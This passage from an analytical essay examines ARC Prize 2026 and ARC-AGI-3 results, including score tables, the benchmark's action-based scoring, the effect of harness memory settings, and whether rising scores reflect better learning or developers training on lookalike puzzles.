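The offline competition closed the rest of the accuracy gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier, and that four teams in all passed 85%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms the winning score.

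Neither article explains how Chen's system works or whether it contains an LLM. The contest allowed no internet access, so the system cannot have called a commercial model while solving the puzzles, but it could have run a smaller LLM on the contest hardware. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which systems adjust themselves to each puzzle as they solve it.

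Smaller systems also improved considerably. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Faisal reports 35.69% on the same leaderboard for a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch. Both scores are slightly above what Gemini 3 Pro scored alone in November 2025, so matching its score no longer required a frontier LLM.

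The cost of Chen's result is uncertain because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* did not give the 2026 computing limits, which were to be announced at the launch. If those limits were similar to the 2025 ones, the system solved puzzles for about $0.22 each, just over 1% of what the Foundation had paid people.

The accuracy gap closed within about a year, as one would expect if engineering was the main obstacle. The efficiency gap, measured in money, closed about as quickly, which is harder to reconcile with the view that closing it required new science. Chen may have found the kind of idea the Foundation was waiting for, or efficiency may also have been mostly an engineering problem. We can't tell which from the score alone. Either way, defenders of the third reading can no longer cite cost per task or the average person's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2. They have to argue from how much the systems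 had already learned about similar puzzles.

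## Whether the systems had seen similar puzzles, and what ARC-AGI-3 showed

The Foundation had already made this argument in its December 2025 year-end review, ARC Prize (2025). It accepted that reasoning models can adapt, but said they do so reliably only when both the underlying model already knows the subject area well and the task offers a way to check answers. ARC puzzles meet the second condition, because a solver can test a rule on the demonstration pairs. Whether they meet the first depends on what developers trained their models on.

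*ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's 2026 paper on its newest test, extends this to a general view of LLMs. It says that LLMs without a reasoning stage still only retrieve and blend what they have memorised, and that even the newest of them do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. It says reasoning models go further but still depend on task-specific training, now on chains of reasoning rather than answers. Chollet designed the test, so this is presumably his position in 2026. It keeps the first reading of his thesis and comes close to the third, that LLM-based systems adapt only near what they know.

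### How a hidden test can be overfit

A model is overfit when it has learned the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern. Hidden test puzzles usually expose this, since memorised answers don't help with them. But the paper describes how a developer could prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing any of them:

1. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them.
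2. A program checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the cycle, possibly for millions of puzzles.

If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, most will be similar to ones the model has practised. For example, the invented grey-cell puzzle would be routine for a model that had practised on thousands of puzzles in which one cell determines which of two procedures applies.

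*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread, quotes Chollet telling Fast Company that this amounts to "preemptive brute forcing". He had called the same practice cheating in June 2024, so he didn't invent the objection to explain away the 2025 scores. NVARC's win in the 2025 competition showed that synthetic puzzles can help a small model.

The Foundation believes something similar has helped commercial models, intentionally or not. Its published evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The Foundation's prompt presents the grids as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. The code is arbitrary, so the model must have learned it from ARC material.

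That is good evidence of exposure to the format, but it doesn't show that Google generated training puzzles, let alone that Deep Think had seen hidden answers. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, and a model could pick up the code from them without special practice. Chollet and colleagues think the exposure helped but say they cannot tell how much. A new kind of test gives better evidence because it shows whether the skill carries over.

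### A test with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing video games. They also checked whether any two games were too alike, which was probably the case if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. Only 25 games are public. The 110 hidden ones are harder and deliberately different, so practising on imitations of the public games should be less useful.

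The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each completed level, the Foundation divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. Later levels carry more weight. In an invented game where the baseline is 10 actions on every level, a system might do as follows:

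| Level | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 3 |
| 4 | not completed | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | not reached | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is about 11%, even though the system completed three of the five levels. It would have scored 40% if it had matched the human baseline on those three. The Foundation stops a system that uses five times as many actions as a human on a level.

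A score of 100% is higher than the average person's, because the baseline leaves out people who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule itself would put the average tester below 100%.

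### The scores from March to November 2026

The table combines the Foundation's launch figures with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the Foundation's own minimal software. A provider adapter uses the model developer's features for keeping track of a long task.

| 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
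| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% | standard |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.40% | standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% | standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | provider adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% | not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% | not stated |
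| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100.00% | provider adapter |

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter. The Foundation's list gives GPT-6's adapter score, so the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 probably come from adapters too.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are the most informative of the early ones. It solved over three quarters of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored less than half a per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people could learn in several minutes. If its ARC-AGI-2 score had reflected a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, it should have done better on the games.

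The way the models failed also fits Chollet's account. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept that idea, and got stuck on the second level. This is much what one would expect if the models were retrieving known programs and running them where they don't fit.

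Scores then rose quickly. When GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that scores would approach the test's ceiling by the end of the year if the trend continued. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling in early September.

### What each harness retains between moves

OpenAI suspected that the test setup was lowering GPT-5.6's score. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 screens.

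OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. The first keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Both runs used the same model, so extra training cannot explain the gain.

Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if they are available to all of a developer's customers and the settings and cost are clearly reported. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or that contain knowledge of its format.

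The distinction matters for deciding how much of the adapting the model does itself. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the strategy in that harness came from people. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games. They remove a handicap by letting a model retain its earlier reasoning, as a human player does, and leave the adapting to the model.

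Memory greatly improved Astra's score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every setting from medium to maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none.

That last figure is the closest ARC-AGI-3 comes to testing the first reading, which concerns LLMs that answer directly. The test is imperfect because the model could presumably still write notes in its replies and could learn from the result of each move. The figure may also mean that the games had become familiar enough to need little reasoning.

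TNW objects that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This is fair criticism of the popular comparison with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. But it doesn't defend the third reading, because that reading is about systems built on LLMs.

### Better learning or more practice

The launch scores support the third reading, and the harness probably explains only a small part of why they were so low. OpenAI's settings tripled GPT-5.6's score, but the same gain would raise a score of 0.5% to only 1.5%. An earlier model might have more than tripled its score, but it would have needed an enormous gain to reach the level of an ordinary player.

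The rise is harder to reconcile with Chollet's claim. According to the Foundation, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. Even in the standard harness, OpenAI's best score went from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, so the change of harness can't explain the rise. Either the new model was much better at learning unfamiliar games, or it had been trained on similar ones.

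There are some reasons to suspect that the systems had practised on similar games. Software can detect automatically when a player completes a level, so the method of generating, checking and training also works for games. Developers saw three sample games in July 2025 and 25 in March 2026. Chollet told Fast Company that he expected the same brute forcing on ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive. The Foundation's paper also lists training on lookalike games among the things its leaderboard should discount.

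The uneven gains across the two tests suggest the same thing. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's October model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. If both tests drew on one general ability to learn, models this good at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles should do better at ARC-AGI-3's games. However, these models may just be worse at keeping track of a long task, or may have run without a suitable adapter.

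Other evidence favours the explanation that the systems got better at learning. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so imitating the public ones should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2. The Foundation observed Astra writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game's state, which the models had failed to do in May. Astra could have acquired that habit by practising on games, but it is still a fairly general skill because it works on games with new rules.

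Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, seems to favour this interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him calling the model a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. Although the quotation comes from OpenAI's launch material, it is a large concession from the organisation that built the games.

Without the training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from practice. If Astra had little practice, it learned unfamiliar games with fewer moves than people, and the third reading is wrong at least for games of this kind. If it had a lot, developers did part of the adapting in advance, and a weaker form of the third reading still holds, namely that LLM-based systems are slow to enter a new area, taking about six months.

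Fewer moves also didn't mean lower costs. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The Foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 per game they attempted. Astra therefore cost roughly sixteen times as much per game, although the cost gap had closed on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3's score doesn't reflect this difference because it is based on moves, not computation.

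### Whether each new test moves the goalposts

In the forum thread that quotes Chollet, one member predicted that LLMs would start to do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say companies had gamed it, and that he would release ARC-AGI-4. Within months, LLMs did start to do well on ARC-AGI-3.

The complaint has some force, because by September 2026 one model had passed 80% on three successive versions of the test. Chollet had set that score in 2024 as the bar for being on track to artificial general intelligence (AGI). However, the model may have been trained in anticipation of those versions. TNW quotes the Foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI" and Knoop as saying there isn't enough evidence to call it that yet.

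Chollet's answer is that no single test was ever the goal. In his December 2024 post about o3, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". ARC-AGI-1 had nearly been solved by then, but ARC-AGI-2 did not yet exist, so he was not responding to the 2025 scores. Lukas Donkers, a designer of the ARC-AGI-3 games, also spoke before those scores rose. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he said that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI had arrived, but that if the test remained unsolved, AGI had not arrived.

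This is a reasonable way to define AGI, but it is less helpful for judging the claim about novelty. A more useful prediction for that purpose is that models that have mastered one format will do badly on a new one, as they did in March 2026.

By Chollet's criterion, the gap has also closed faster with each version. Systems took about five years to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

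The planned ARC-AGI-4 would repeat the experiment with models that can already learn the games. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. First-day scores will be more informative than scores six months later, because developers will have had little chance to practise on it. Low scores would repeat the pattern of March 2026, while high scores would be very hard to attribute to preparation. Innovation is also difficult to check automatically, so the test may show whether reasoning models depend on verifiable answers as much as the Foundation believes.
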